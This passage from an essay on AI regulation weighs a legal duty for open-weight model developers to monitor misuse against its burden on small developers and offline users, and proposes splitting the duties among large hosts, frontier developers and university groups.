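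A good argument for such a duty is that a developer that publishes a dangerous model puts people who never chose to use it at risk, and cannot take the model back. Özcan and colleagues add that outsiders cannot check whether companies follow their voluntary safety frameworks, and that people may discover a dangerous capability only after somebody has misused it. Z.ai, Meta and Alibaba could all afford to look for misuse, at least on their own services.

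A small developer could find a general duty to monitor impossible to meet. It cannot see what happens on a private machine unless the software sends data back, and many people choose open models because they don't do this. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A developer facing fines for missing misuse of such a model might stop publishing weights or offer only a hosted service. Large companies would comply more easily, so the law could leave open models mainly to firms that already have the most feedback.

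Much of this conflict disappears if each duty falls on whoever can carry it out. Large hosts have the conversations, so the law could require them to count serious failures and pass on flagged cases with personal details removed. It could require developers of the most capable models to arrange outside tests before release and publish the results. It could reasonably require a university group to keep a working address for reports, warn users about known faults and say which version corrects them. Private machines would still be unmonitored, which is a real risk for a model as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.3 but a small one for a model that identifies diseased leaves.
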